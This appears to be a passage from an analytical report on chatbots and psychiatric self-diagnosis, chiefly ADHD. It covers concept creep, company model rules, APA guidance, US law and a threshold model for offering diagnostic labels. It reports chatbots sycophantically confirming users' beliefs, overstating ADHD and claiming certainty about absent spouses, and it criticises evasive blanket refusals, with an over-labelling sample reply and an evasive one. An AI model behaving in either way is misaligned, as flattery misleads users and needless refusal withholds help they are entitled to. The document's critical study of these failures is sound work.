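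A word's breadth can rise without people using it wrongly. If psychologists who study trauma in soldiers start to study it in firefighters and refugees too, their sentences about trauma will become more varied even if they keep the same definition. Psychologists' abstracts are also a poor guide to how people use the word in everyday conversation.

### Broad concepts and self-diagnosis

People differ in how broadly they define mental disorder, and those with broader definitions diagnose themselves more often. Haslam and Tse (2024), in *Public awareness of mental illness*, distinguish this breadth from knowledge. Someone can be good at telling a disorder from ordinary distress and still have a very low threshold for calling something a disorder.

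Suppose two people each read 100 descriptions, of which 20 show a disorder and 80 don't.

| | Disorders recognised | Disorders missed | Ordinary distress called a disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow concept | 12 of 20 | 8 | 8 of 80 |
| Broad concept | 18 of 20 | 2 | 32 of 80 |

Under signal detection theory, the statistical model Haslam and Tse use, these two people are equally good at telling the cases apart and differ only in their threshold. The same was true of the two small language models that rated depression with very different thresholds. An awareness campaign that lowers people's threshold will help them recognise more disorders, but will also produce more false alarms unless their knowledge improves too.

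In questionnaire studies, how broadly people define mental illness is almost unrelated to how much they know about it. Altmann and colleagues report that among equally distressed people, those with broader concepts were more likely to have diagnosed themselves without a professional, even after the researchers adjusted for impairment, knowledge and stigmatising attitudes. This is a correlation. A broad concept may lead people to diagnose themselves, but people who have done so may also begin to see more experiences as symptoms. People with broader concepts also tend to stigmatise mental illness less and to be more willing to seek help.

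Concept creep could start a loop if the people newly included in a wider category then changed it further. In a 2016 article, Haslam suggests three ways a wider concept of disorder might affect people. It might make disorder seem normal, so that people accept it more easily and experts relax the boundaries again. It might make more people believe that they have a brain disease and can't recover. Or it might lead more people to see themselves as victims with little power to act. Only the first would complete the loop by changing the category again. Haslam found surprisingly little research on any of the three.

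### Whether language models close the loop

Chatbots don't fit neatly into Hacking's five elements. They spread knowledge to a large public, as talk shows did, and a user may treat one as an expert. But the experts on multiple personality met their patients repeatedly, saw them change and revised their theories. A language model doesn't normally change during a chat. Its users can affect what it has learned only when a developer trains a new version on their chats or on other text that reflects how people now talk.

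A loop that runs through chatbots and clinics would need every link in this table.

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic language from chatbots enters ordinary speech | Plausible |
| People bring labels from chatbots to clinicians | Measured, but only roughly |
| Clinicians diagnose differently as a result | Plausible |
| Official criteria change as a result | Unsupported |
| Later models learn from the resulting text | Plausible |
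| Those models then apply labels more widely | Unsupported |

Chatbots have already affected which words appear in print. "Delve", which ChatGPT used unusually often, became much more common in scientific papers soon after the chatbot's release. But many scientists were using chatbots to help write those papers, so the word's spread doesn't show that they had started using it themselves. Diagnostic terms are harder to trace, because they were spreading on social media before chatbots existed. The psychology abstracts that Baes and colleagues analysed end in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Newer texts could show whether the meaning of "trauma" has broadened faster since then, but not whether chatbots were the reason. An experiment could assign some people to discuss a problem with a chatbot and others to read an article about it, then compare how they describe the problem to a friend a month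 later.

If chatbots affect how people talk about distress, their effect could be unusually uniform, and a loop requires many people to change in the same way. A few companies supply the models that answer most users, and all six models in the autism experiment changed their advice about invitations in the same direction. But models' answers also differ, as they did on depression and partner violence. Chatbots may therefore spread a common vocabulary while differing on whom it fits, and that vocabulary could be enough to make people's accounts of their distress more alike.

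**The clinic.** The best evidence for this link is the American Psychological Association's survey, which shows that labels from chatbots reach clinicians. It doesn't show whether patients describe their symptoms in the chatbot's words, or whether they would have picked up the same label from TikTok without the chatbot.

Haslam and Tse warn that patients may ask a clinician to confirm a self-diagnosis, and that some clinicians agree in order to secure treatment or special arrangements for the patient. Clinicians may also change their idea of a disorder after hearing many similar accounts, as Gauld and colleagues describe. But clinicians can also reject a self-diagnosis, as those at the Turin clinic did for about a third of their patients. Researchers could test for a change by giving clinicians the same written cases every few years and checking whether they begin to diagnose milder ones.

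Chatbots can't have had much influence on the official diagnostic criteria yet, because the latest revision of the DSM came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. The changes that loosened the criteria for ADHD and autism are even older.

Developers train new models partly on recent text from the web, which includes posts by people who have adopted a label and text that earlier models wrote. New models will therefore probably learn some of the language that earlier chatbots spread. They won't necessarily diagnose more freely, because developers also adjust a model's behaviour after this training. These adjustments can have the opposite effect, as Anthropic's training against sycophancy was meant to.

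Researchers could test this last link fairly easily by giving successive language models the graded descriptions from which Altmann and colleagues took their borderline cases. If newer models called milder and milder versions a disorder, their concept of disorder would have broadened. Researchers would still have to find out whether the training text or a developer's decision caused the change.

There may also be a shorter loop that bypasses the clinic. Someone gets a label from a chatbot and writes about it on a forum, and a later model learns from the post. The popular meaning of "ADHD" could then widen while the DSM stayed the same. Hacking's framework allows for this, because it counts popular beliefs as part of the knowledge about a category. This loop doesn't have to wait for a new manual, so it could run faster. But the evidence for its first and last steps is no better than for those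 of the longer loop.

### A warning from clinicians

In a November 2026 opinion piece, *The future of psychiatric diagnosis and self-understanding*, the clinicians and researchers Veldmeijer, Frances and van Os argue that chatbots could make more people identify with psychiatric diagnoses. Allen Frances, who led the work on the DSM's fourth edition, has long criticised the fifth for turning ordinary troubles into disorders.

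Veldmeijer and colleagues begin with reification, the tendency to treat a diagnosis as a thing people have, or even as what they are. Chatbots may strengthen this habit because they are always available, seem empathetic and tend to confirm what users already think. The researchers fear that diagnostic language "could spread like wildfire" and that more people will then seek professional help for everyday problems when care is already scarce.

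The article presents no new data, so it doesn't strengthen any of the links in the table. Its claim that chatbots confirm users' own explanations has some experimental support, but its suggestion that they do so "uncritically" goes too far. In the ADHD experiment, most replies did not overstate the case even when the user was most insistent. The article also predicts a rise in demand for care, which would be hard to separate from the rise in ADHD referrals that began before ChatGPT. It does not discuss whether the language that chatbots spread will shape later models.

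Veldmeijer and colleagues would keep diagnoses, but as tentative statements "written in pencil" within a formulation of the person's own life and needs. This could weaken a loop at its first step. Someone who hears that ADHD is one possible account of their difficulties, and that their clinician may revise it, has less reason to reorganise their life around the diagnosis.

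## What company rules, professional guidance and law say about diagnosis by chatbots

A psychiatrist can lose their licence for diagnosing carelessly, but chatbots are not licensed. What a chatbot tells a user about ADHD depends mainly on the rules its developer sets and trains it to follow. Professional bodies can advise users and clinicians but have no authority over the chatbot. Legislators and regulators have authority over the companies but have mostly focused on therapy and medical devices.

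### What OpenAI tells its models about diagnosis

OpenAI publishes the rules it intends its models to follow in a document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version, since replaced, included two rules that apply directly to diagnosis (OpenAI, 2025).

One OpenAI guideline covered medical, legal and financial questions. The model should give information but not "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". In the example, a user gets dizzy when standing up and asks what is wrong. The approved reply explains that this is typically orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure, then lists common causes such as dehydration and tells the user when to see a doctor. The rejected reply is just "You have orthostatic hypotension."

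Both replies name the same condition, so OpenAI was not asking its models to avoid diagnostic terms. By analogy, a model could tell someone that ADHD is one of many causes of poor concentration, but not that they have it. "This sounds like ADHD" falls somewhere between the two. The word "typically" in the approved reply is accurate for dizziness on standing, but using it here would overstate how often ADHD is the cause, because most people who have trouble concentrating don't have ADHD.

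The other rule covered conversations about mental health and was worded more strictly. Under this rule, the model should avoid "providing diagnoses," recommending specific treatments, or pretending to know what the user is going through. It should instead help users explore what they are experiencing and point them to further help. The rule did not define a diagnosis, which left room for replies that cautiously frame an experience in diagnostic terms. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a distressed user believes that newscasters can read their thoughts, and the approved reply explains that this "can be a symptom" some people notice under stress.

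OpenAI also counted evasion as a failure. It rejected a reply that tried to change the subject when a user was suicidal, and one that only declined to give advice when a user asked about shares. A chatbot that answered every question about ADHD with "I can't diagnose you" would therefore have fallen short of the Spec.

### Which of these rules a user could override

Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority that determines who can override it. The mental health rule was at the "user" level, so users could explicitly override it. Read literally, this meant a user could do so by writing "skip the caution and diagnose me". The rule on professional advice was at the "developer" level, so a company that built an app on OpenAI's models could override it, but a user could not.

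A third rule, at the "root" level that neither users nor developers can override, prohibited the model from endorsing or building up a belief that has no basis and could cause the user psychological distress. It is unclear whether this would apply to someone who is certain they have ADHD because of a few videos. The belief may be ungrounded, but many people find the label a relief. OpenAI's examples were far more extreme, such as a user who hasn't slept for two nights and wants to fly to Iceland to "connect the final dots".

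Some of the guidance is also relevant to people outside the conversation. OpenAI listed "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the errors its models should limit. In another example, a user asks whether to break up with a man. In the approved reply, the model leaves the decision to the user and asks when things began to change, while in the rejected one it answers "Honestly? Yes." The approved approach protects the user's freedom to decide but does little for the man, because a model could leave the decision to the user and still call him a narcissist.

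### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The guidance is now based on five values: staying faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and acting with care.

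Two of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec, honesty and care, could make a model more cautious about suggesting a diagnosis. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and care includes following relevant professional norms. Psychiatrists' norm of examining people before diagnosing them is an obvious candidate. But these values are too broad to determine how strongly a model may suggest ADHD to someone who has described three symptoms.

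Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and in practice, with the levels of authority essentially unchanged. The distinction between naming a possibility and declaring a diagnosis therefore probably survives, though the 2025 wording may not. Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases. Possible ADHD is a difficult case because a model can do harm either by confirming it or by refusing to discuss it.

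One new passage that Mowshowitz quotes applies to a user who wants a label confirmed. It criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and says GPT should consider what the user might want after learning more, noticing "overlooked consequences" or taking time to think. After some thought, a user who asks for confirmation might prefer to hear that poor sleep can cause the same symptoms. The model may raise this possibility, but it must not decide for the user what they would conclude.

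The revision also adds guidance on memories and earlier conversations. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adjust to the information it has about a user without overgeneralizing, and should work that information in silently or naturally where it can. The warning against overgeneralizing is relevant to the autism experiment, in which models told of a user's diagnosis more often advised staying at home. Working the information in silently could make such errors harder to catch. If a user doesn't know that a stored note that they have ADHD affected the model's advice about a quarrel, they can't object to its use.

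OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, but they don't always follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, quotes OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Qin and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes overstated the case for ADHD, but they tested it before OpenAI revised the Spec, so their results can't show whether the revision helped.

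### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic published its equivalent document, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI sets out principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. The constitution therefore has no separate rule on psychiatric diagnosis. Under it, Claude should give frank advice suited to the person's situation, avoid sycophancy, and express no more or less confidence than it has. Claude suggests professional help by default when people discuss personal struggles, but a user can ask it to stop if nothing indicates a risk.

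Under this approach, Claude may tell someone that their account fits ADHD if the evidence supports that, but it should not do so if the user is merely convinced they have it. The same standard ought to have stopped Claude from telling users that it was "100% certain" about their spouses. Much therefore depends on how well Claude judges its own uncertainty, and the constitution contains no checklist for assessing ADHD or a partner who isn't in the conversation.

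Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, the instructions it places before each conversation in its apps. The 2025 prompts were more specific, but they dealt with severe problems. In them, Anthropic told Claude not to reinforce a user's beliefs if the user showed signs of mania, psychosis or losing touch with reality. That instruction didn't cover someone who calmly wonders whether they have ADHD.

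Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app are much shorter than either document. They cover dangerous content and factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, such as claims that contradict medical consensus. A reply that wrongly suggests ADHD to a tired parent is a mistake about one person and doesn't contradict medical consensus, so it is harder to catch with a general policy on accuracy.

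### The American Psychological Association's guide

In June 2026 the American Psychological Association released a guide for people who use AI for mental health information, along with its survey of psychologists. An advisory panel of experts in digital mental health, clinical psychology and the well-being of young people helped to develop it. The association's position is that AI is not a safe or effective replacement for a qualified professional. It makes four main recommendations to users:

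- Check any mental health or medical information from AI with a health care practitioner.
- Ask for strategies that match research-backed forms of therapy.
- Prompt the AI to challenge your thinking or offer other perspectives.
- Limit your use so that it doesn't interfere with sleep, hobbies, school, work or social life.

The first recommendation would prevent most of the harm from a wrong label, but many people ask a chatbot because they can't see a practitioner or would have to wait years. The third is the most useful for someone considering a possible diagnosis on their own. They can ask what else would explain their symptoms, or what would count against ADHD. The nocebo lesson that reduced self-diagnosis in the Toronto trial included a similar request. But this recommendation depends on users thinking to ask, and those who are already convinced are unlikely to.

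The psychologists in the survey did not favour a general ban. While 54% were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, 93% had concerns about certain patients doing so, and 94% thought current chatbots can't treat conditions with enough nuance. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with a chatbot, 68% had noticed patients feeling supported or validated by it, and 36% reported patients growing dependent on it.

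*APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), from the medical reference service epocrates, advises clinicians to ask patients whether they use chatbots for support and to watch for dependency or distorted thinking. The wording of this advice is epocrates' own, not the APA's. The American Psychological Association's *Discussing AI use in therapy* explains to clinicians how to talk with patients who use chatbots for emotional support. A patient who arrives with a plausible but unconfirmed label presents a different problem from emotional support or delusions. Such a patient may be neither dependent nor deluded, but the clinician still has to find out whether the label is right.

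### When software becomes a medical device

Under US federal law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for use in "the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or to treat or prevent disease. The same program could therefore be a device or not, depending on its intended use. The FDA judges this mainly by what the company claims about the product, though it can also consider the design and the circumstances of sale.

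In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a condition. Under a policy updated in January 2026, the FDA also doesn't enforce device rules against low-risk wellness products. An app that teaches breathing exercises for everyday stress can qualify as a wellness product, but an app whose maker claims that it detects an anxiety disorder can't, even if both apps ask users the same questions about their week.

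In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI for mental health. At that time, the agency had authorised no generative AI device for a mental health purpose. The committee discussed what evidence and monitoring such products would need, but its advice is not binding. The meeting was about medical devices, so it did not settle what general assistants may tell their users.

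The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can stay outside medical device rules by stating that the product has no medical purpose. When OpenAI introduced a health feature for ChatGPT in January 2026, for example, it said the feature was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement may not protect a company if the product's design or advertising suggests a medical purpose. But if a chatbot that people use for recipes and homework sometimes says a user's troubles sound like ADHD, that alone is weak evidence that the company intends the chatbot for diagnosis.

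### Illinois, Nevada and Utah

Three states passed laws on AI and therapy in 2025. The laws differ in whom they bind and in how close they come to covering an ordinary chat about ADHD. The table describes the laws as passed, and its last column is an interpretation of the text, not a court's ruling.

| State | Main rules | Whom they bind | Do they reach "this sounds like ADHD" from a general assistant? |
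|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No one may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. | Companies and individuals offering therapy; licensed professionals | Unclear |
| Nevada | Providers may not represent AI as capable of professional mental health care, or offer AI programmed specifically to provide it. | AI providers; the law also restricts licensed professionals and public schools | Probably not, unless the assistant poses as a professional |
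| Utah | Suppliers must disclose that the chatbot is not human. The law restricts advertising and the sale of users' health data. | Suppliers of "mental health chatbots" | Probably not, and it doesn't ban such remarks |

Illinois comes closest to restricting diagnosis by chatbots. Its law defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, which could cover much of what chatbots do, but it exempts self-help and educational material that doesn't purport to be therapy. A regulator could argue that a chatbot that applies the criteria for ADHD to one user's life is offering a diagnostic service. The company could answer that it offers a general tool that passes on public information. The regulator's argument is stronger the more personal the reply is, and personal replies are much of what attracts people to chatbots. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each.

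Nevada's law, which carries fines of up to $15,000, targets false credentials and products built for mental health care. A provider whose chatbot called itself a psychiatrist would clearly risk a fine, but a general assistant that introduces itself as an AI and then suggests that a user has ADHD doesn't claim to be a clinician.

Utah permits mental health chatbots and regulates how companies run them. It defines them partly by what the supplier claims and partly by whether a reasonable person would believe that the chatbot can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. Some users believe this about general assistants, so a supplier can't rely entirely on its own description. A chatbot covered by the law could still tell a user that they might have ADHD, as long as it made clear that it was not human.

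These laws protect people who seek or receive care, so they do little to help a husband whose wife's chatbot calls him a narcissist. The chatbot could misjudge him completely and still comply with all of them.

### What falls between the rules

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that her missed deadlines are "executive dysfunction" and that many people with her history "turn out to be neurodivergent". Most of the specific rules wouldn't apply to this reply, because the chatbot hasn't stated a diagnosis, recommended a treatment or claimed a licence, and she isn't in crisis. She may still conclude that she has ADHD, just as if the chatbot had told her so.

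The broader principles do apply to her case. OpenAI requires honesty about uncertainty and Anthropic requires calibrated confidence. Both requirements count against the reply, because nobody has asked about her childhood or her sleep. But these are the companies' own standards, and outsiders can't easily check whether one reply among billions met them. Adding "only a professional can diagnose you" would bring the reply closer to the wording of the rules, but it wouldn't add any evidence for the suggestion.

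Legislators have reasons to leave some of this gap open. A law that barred chatbots from mentioning ADHD without a clinician would also stop them from telling a 40-year-old woman about a disorder her doctors had missed. It would restrict chatbots more than library books or friends. Formal diagnosis and treatment are easier to regulate because they are easier to recognise, whereas a chatbot may frame someone's experience as a disorder with one word in a sympathetic paragraph.

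Courts may set limits on medical advice from chatbots before legislators do. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports on an October 2026 lawsuit by David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, who alleges that OpenAI broke California law. Rosenthal says that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and gave him dosing instructions, and that he was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. His claims concern treatment, so even if he wins, the court may not have to decide whether suggesting a diagnosis counts as practising medicine.

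Developers' tests have also focused on the most serious cases. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that most evaluations of AI in mental health have concentrated on emergencies, which leaves a gap in what is known about other conversations. It built its benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts to cover a wider range, including everyday stress and difficult relationships. These are the conversations in which a label is likely to come up without anyone asking for a diagnosis.

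## How a model could decide when and how to offer a diagnostic frame

The companies' rules leave much to the model's judgment, and the model can err by offering a label that doesn't fit or withholding one that does. Qin and colleagues call the resulting harms overmedicalization and under-recognition, and want digital tools to avoid both.

### A threshold for offering a label

Doctors face a similar choice when they must decide on a treatment without being sure of the diagnosis. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely a disease has to be before treating it does more good than harm, a result restated in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018). *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues, 2013) points out that the same reasoning applies to other decisions, such as telling a patient about an untreatable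 disease or referring them elsewhere. This reasoning can also apply to offering a label.

Let p be the probability that the label fits, B the benefit of offering it if it fits, and C the cost of offering it if it doesn't. Offering the label is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C).

If a correct label would help as much as a wrong one would harm, the label has to be more likely right than wrong for the model to offer it. If the benefit would be three times the harm, a probability above 25% is enough.

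The wording of the reply affects both values. The numbers in this table are invented to show how.

| Wording of the reply | B | C | Offer the label if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have ADHD." | 10 | 15 | 60% |
| "This might be ADHD." | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| ADHD as one possibility, with what would count against it and a clear next step | 8 | 1 | 11% |

Tentative wording brings slightly less relief than a definite answer, but it does much less harm when the label is wrong, because someone who knows what would count against ADHD can discover the mistake. In the screening example at the start, about 14% of people with a positive result had ADHD, so a positive result there would justify only the last of the three replies.

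Some evidence suggests that explanation reduces the harm a diagnostic label can do. In the Toronto trial, a short lesson on the nocebo effect reduced the number of students who came to think they might have ADHD. *Institutional Epistemic Isolation in Psychiatric Healthcare* argues that when a diagnosis hurts a patient, prejudice against the illness and a lack of explanation cause the harm, not the word itself. A chatbot can supply the explanation but can't remove other people's prejudice, so offering a label always carries some risk of harm.

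Asking a question can be better than offering or withholding a diagnostic label. Bisoffi and colleagues explain that a test is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. In the rainy season in Burkina Faso, malaria caused 63% of fevers in children under five, so a nurse should treat them without testing. Among older patients the figure was 25%, and a test could change the decision, at least if one ignored its price. By the same logic, a chatbot should ask whether symptoms began in childhood if a "no" would lead it to stop considering ADHD, and skip questions whose answers wouldn't change its advice.

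### What the rule leaves out

Nobody has measured B and C for psychiatric labels, and they differ from person to person. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. If a user minds a wrong label three times as much as the table assumes, C in the last row rises from 1 to 3 and the threshold from 11% to 27%. One can also infer someone's values from their choices. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A chatbot could similarly ask whether a user wants to hear about unlikely possibilities.

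The rule can also count the same thing twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the classic threshold fails when the definition of a disease includes the outcomes that treatment is supposed to prevent. The definition of ADHD includes impairment, so if trouble at work raises both the estimated probability of ADHD and the estimated benefit of naming it, the model may give that trouble too much weight.

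Treating a label as either fitting or not is also a simplification. Voerman and colleagues criticise the assumption that people either have a mental disorder or don't, as with a broken bone. Clinicians sometimes need to set a threshold, but a person just below it may have much the same troubles as a person just above it.

Finally, B and C include only effects on the user. Wrong labels can also affect people who never used the chatbot, by lengthening waiting lists and helping to widen a diagnostic category. If this added 0.5 to C in the last row, the threshold would rise from 11% to about 16%. The effect on others can also be good. Gauld and colleagues argue that clinicians can refine a category by listening to the people in it. Either effect is tiny in one conversation, but a developer sets the model's behaviour for millions of conversations.

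### What to consider before naming a disorder

Someone who asks "could this be ADHD?" already has the label in mind, so the model should answer the question. Introducing a disorder that nobody has mentioned is a bigger step. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* recommends that clinicians discuss the diagnostic process openly and negotiate it with the patient, because a diagnosis can affect identity and rights. A model could ask whether the user would like to hear about conditions that might be relevant. It can't always wait for a request, though. People can hardly ask for information they don't know exists, as Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) point out in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*

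The model then has to judge the evidence about when the trouble began, where it occurs and what damage it does. Vivid language can mislead it. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) found that when models overestimated the distress in people's posts, they had mostly given too much weight to a striking phrase or inferred an impairment. For example, someone who writes "my brain is broken" hasn't said that they are failing at work. Applying a rubric literally corrected some of these errors but overcorrected others. More facts don't always help either. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) found that models performed no better in a test of emergency triage when they received evidence beyond the patient's first complaint.

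A model should give other explanations the same attention as ADHD. Qin and colleagues included eight in their scenarios: lack of sleep, anxiety, depressive symptoms, acute stress, burnout, substance use, manic symptoms, and heavy screen use that disrupts sleep. When the user disclosed one of these, ChatGPT recognised it appropriately in 91.3% of replies, Gemini in 85.0% and Doubao in 75.0%. If poor sleep is the better explanation, most of the reply should be about sleep, instead of mentioning it only at the end of a reply about ADHD.

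A person who barely sleeps, feels unstoppable and is spending their savings may be manic and needs help soon. The more dangerous a condition is when untreated, the lower the probability that justifies acting on it. Bisoffi and colleagues calculated this threshold for malaria, counting only deaths and assuming that the drug kills one patient in 10,000 at any age. Treatment was worthwhile for a young child at a 0.3% probability of malaria, but for older patients only at 7%, because untreated malaria killed far more of the young children. In a psychiatric emergency, the model can tell someone to get help today without naming a disorder.

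A label is more useful if it leads to practical help. People in the workshops held by Voerman and colleagues valued diagnoses for recognition, treatment advice, and access to specialised care, sick leave and social security. The label ADHD, for example, can lead to an assessment and medication. But if the person would get the same advice without the label, such as to sleep more and ask for written instructions at work, the label adds little beyond recognition.

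A model should be more cautious with young users. Qin and colleagues warn against extending their findings to children, whose assessment depends on parents, teachers and the child's stage of development. But avoiding the subject has drawbacks here too. In *The lived experience of French parents concerning the diagnosis of their children*, parents of young people with borderline personality disorder wanted clinicians to involve them earlier, even while the diagnosis was tentative. A model can describe a teenager's difficulties in terms of their school day and suggest talking to a parent, or to another adult if home is part of the problem.

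Under the rule, a model will rarely offer a label for someone who isn't in the conversation. Much of the harm from a wrong label falls on that person, and the user can make most decisions with only a description of how that person behaves.

### Choosing a form of reply

Naming a disorder is only one way to respond to someone who can't concentrate.

| Response | Example | Works best when | Main risk |
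|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | "You keep losing the thread in long meetings." | The model knows little, or the user wants to feel understood | The user never hears of a condition they may have |
| A question | "Were you like this at school?" | The answer could change the advice | A long series feels like an interrogation |
| Several hypotheses | "Poor sleep, worry and ADHD can all do this." | No explanation stands out | The user can't tell which is likely |
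| A named possibility with what would count against it | "It could be ADHD, but that's unlikely if it only began this year." | The user asks about a disorder, or one stands out | The user remembers only the name |
| Referral | "An assessment makes sense. Take your school reports." | The evidence is fairly strong, or the situation is urgent | It means little if everyone gets it |
| A formulation in the user's own words | "You work late to catch up, sleep badly and fall further behind." | The model knows a good deal about the person's life | A neat story can be wrong |

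Models seem to ask too few questions. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on general medical complaints that patients disclosed in stages. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 19.0% of cases, or 33.5% when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The most common mistake was to recommend non-urgent medical care too early. A limit on reply length may have cut off some questions, but long replies can also hide them. When a user wrote only that they felt dizzy, ChatGPT gave first-aid advice, a long list of emergency signs and several possible causes before asking anything.

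*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health interventions that models recommend, found that 85.4% of replies to unconstrained requests about adult ADHD advised consulting a professional. The advice is often sound, but if almost everyone gets it, a user can't tell whether they in particular need a professional. Qin and colleagues consider it unrealistic to send everyone to one, since assessments can be slow and expensive. They would have a model explain when an assessment is warranted, what to write down beforehand, and what can stay uncertain in the meantime.

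A formulation can help without a label. Voerman and colleagues propose replacing the idea of a mental disorder with that of a "problem-sustaining pattern", in which biological, psychological or social factors keep undermining a person's efforts to solve everyday problems. The late nights in the table are a simple example, and they suggest where to break the pattern. But Voerman and colleagues insist that people want to know what is actually going on, not just hear a convincing story. Language models produce convincing stories easily, so a model should present a formulation as a guess and ask the user to correct it.

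### How clinicians talk about uncertain diagnoses

Research on doctors offers some guidance on wording. Cox and colleagues showed 111 members of the British public two versions of a filmed consultation about either headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor discussed the uncertainty in one version and didn't mention it in the other. An estimated 64% of people preferred the version that discussed it, although that version raised worry by 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It had no clear effect on trust.

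Another experiment seems to contradict this. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022), a review of 19 studies, describes a study of 71 parents who read about a child's abdominal pain. Parents trusted a doctor who was explicitly "not sure" less than one who conveyed the uncertainty indirectly, and listing possible diagnoses worked better.

Both results make sense if patients value the explanation more than the admission of doubt. The open version in the British study contained more information as well as more uncertainty, and the most common reason for preferring it was wanting to be better informed. Dahm and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors who admitted uncertainty had more satisfied patients only if they also gave information and treated the patient as a partner. A chatbot should therefore explain its uncertainty as well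 as admit it, for example by saying that poor sleep is the most likely cause and that ADHD is less likely because the trouble is new.

Withholding a diagnostic label can also hurt people. *Service user perspectives and experiences of their diagnosis of psychotic major depression* quotes a person whose team had thought it best "not to put a label on me". Many interviewees were frustrated that nobody had told them their diagnosis or explained it, and felt that knowing would have helped them understand themselves. The *European Psychiatric Association policy paper on ethical aspects in communication with patients* reports that clinicians often use vague substitutes for the names of severe disorders, although the limited research mostly finds that informing patients benefits them.

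Clinicians had kept a diagnosis from these patients, so the patients had a stronger claim to hear it than anyone has to hear a chatbot's guess. None of this research involved chatbots, and people may react differently to doubt from a chatbot that hasn't examined them.

### One conversation in three versions

Suppose a 34-year-old man writes that he hasn't been able to focus since he changed jobs four months ago. He rereads emails and loses track in meetings. He has been watching ADHD videos and recognises himself in all of them, so he asks whether he has the condition.

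An over-labelling reply might be: "So many adults with ADHD would recognise this. Rereading emails and drifting off in meetings are classic signs, and a new job often exposes ADHD that an old routine had hidden. I can't diagnose you, but everything you describe points to ADHD."

The reply includes a disclaimer, and it is persuasive because a change of routine can expose ADHD in some people. But it uses that fact to treat the recent start, which is the best evidence against ADHD, as evidence for it. Sharma and colleagues listed "you could very well have ADHD" as an example of unjustified confidence. They also described a subtler fault, in which an AI keeps confirming that traits are common in autistic people without mentioning that other people have them too.

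An evasive reply might be: "I'm not able to diagnose medical conditions. Many things can affect concentration. If you're concerned, please speak to a qualified healthcare professional." This is true, but he probably knew it already. He still doesn't know whether four months matters or what to tell a doctor, and he may go back to the videos for an answer.

A calibrated reply might be, "It could be ADHD, but I doubt it, because ADHD starts in childhood and your trouble started with this job. Worry, poor sleep or having a lot to learn could explain it. The videos aren't much evidence, since most people sometimes do what they describe. Were you like this at school or in earlier jobs? How have you slept since you started?"

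The question about school could change the advice. Suppose that the model puts the chance of ADHD at 15%. Suppose also that 90% of adults with ADHD would report clear trouble in childhood, compared with 20% of adults without it. If he says yes, the chance becomes

0.90 × 0.15 / (0.90 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.135 / 0.305, or about 44%.

If he says no, the probability falls to about 2%. By the invented thresholds in the earlier table, 15% justifies mentioning ADHD alongside other possible explanations, 44% justifies recommending an assessment but not telling him he has ADHD, and 2% is a reason to drop the idea.

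If a man who thinks he has ADHD says that school was fine but he now works until midnight and sleeps five hours, the model could reply, "Then I'd put ADHD aside for now. You work late to catch up, and the lack of sleep probably slows you down the next day. Could you protect your sleep for two or three weeks? If nothing changes, I'd suggest seeing a doctor." If his teachers complained every year and he lost two earlier jobs over missed deadlines, the model could suggest an assessment and recommend bringing his school reports. If he only insists he is sure, the model should keep its estimate and explain what kind of fact would change it.

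### Two objections

Many adults want a direct answer and may resent a chatbot that decides what they can handle. Their resentment is reasonable if the chatbot withholds a possibility only to spare them worry. *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* argues that the benefits of telling patients about diagnostic uncertainty can justify worrying them. But the calibrated reply does answer the man's question directly, by telling him that he probably doesn't have ADHD. His wishes can also change B and C. If he wants to hear about a disorder even at a probability of 5%, the model should name it and give him that estimate. But demanding certainty doesn't change p, so it doesn't entitle him to a more certain answer.

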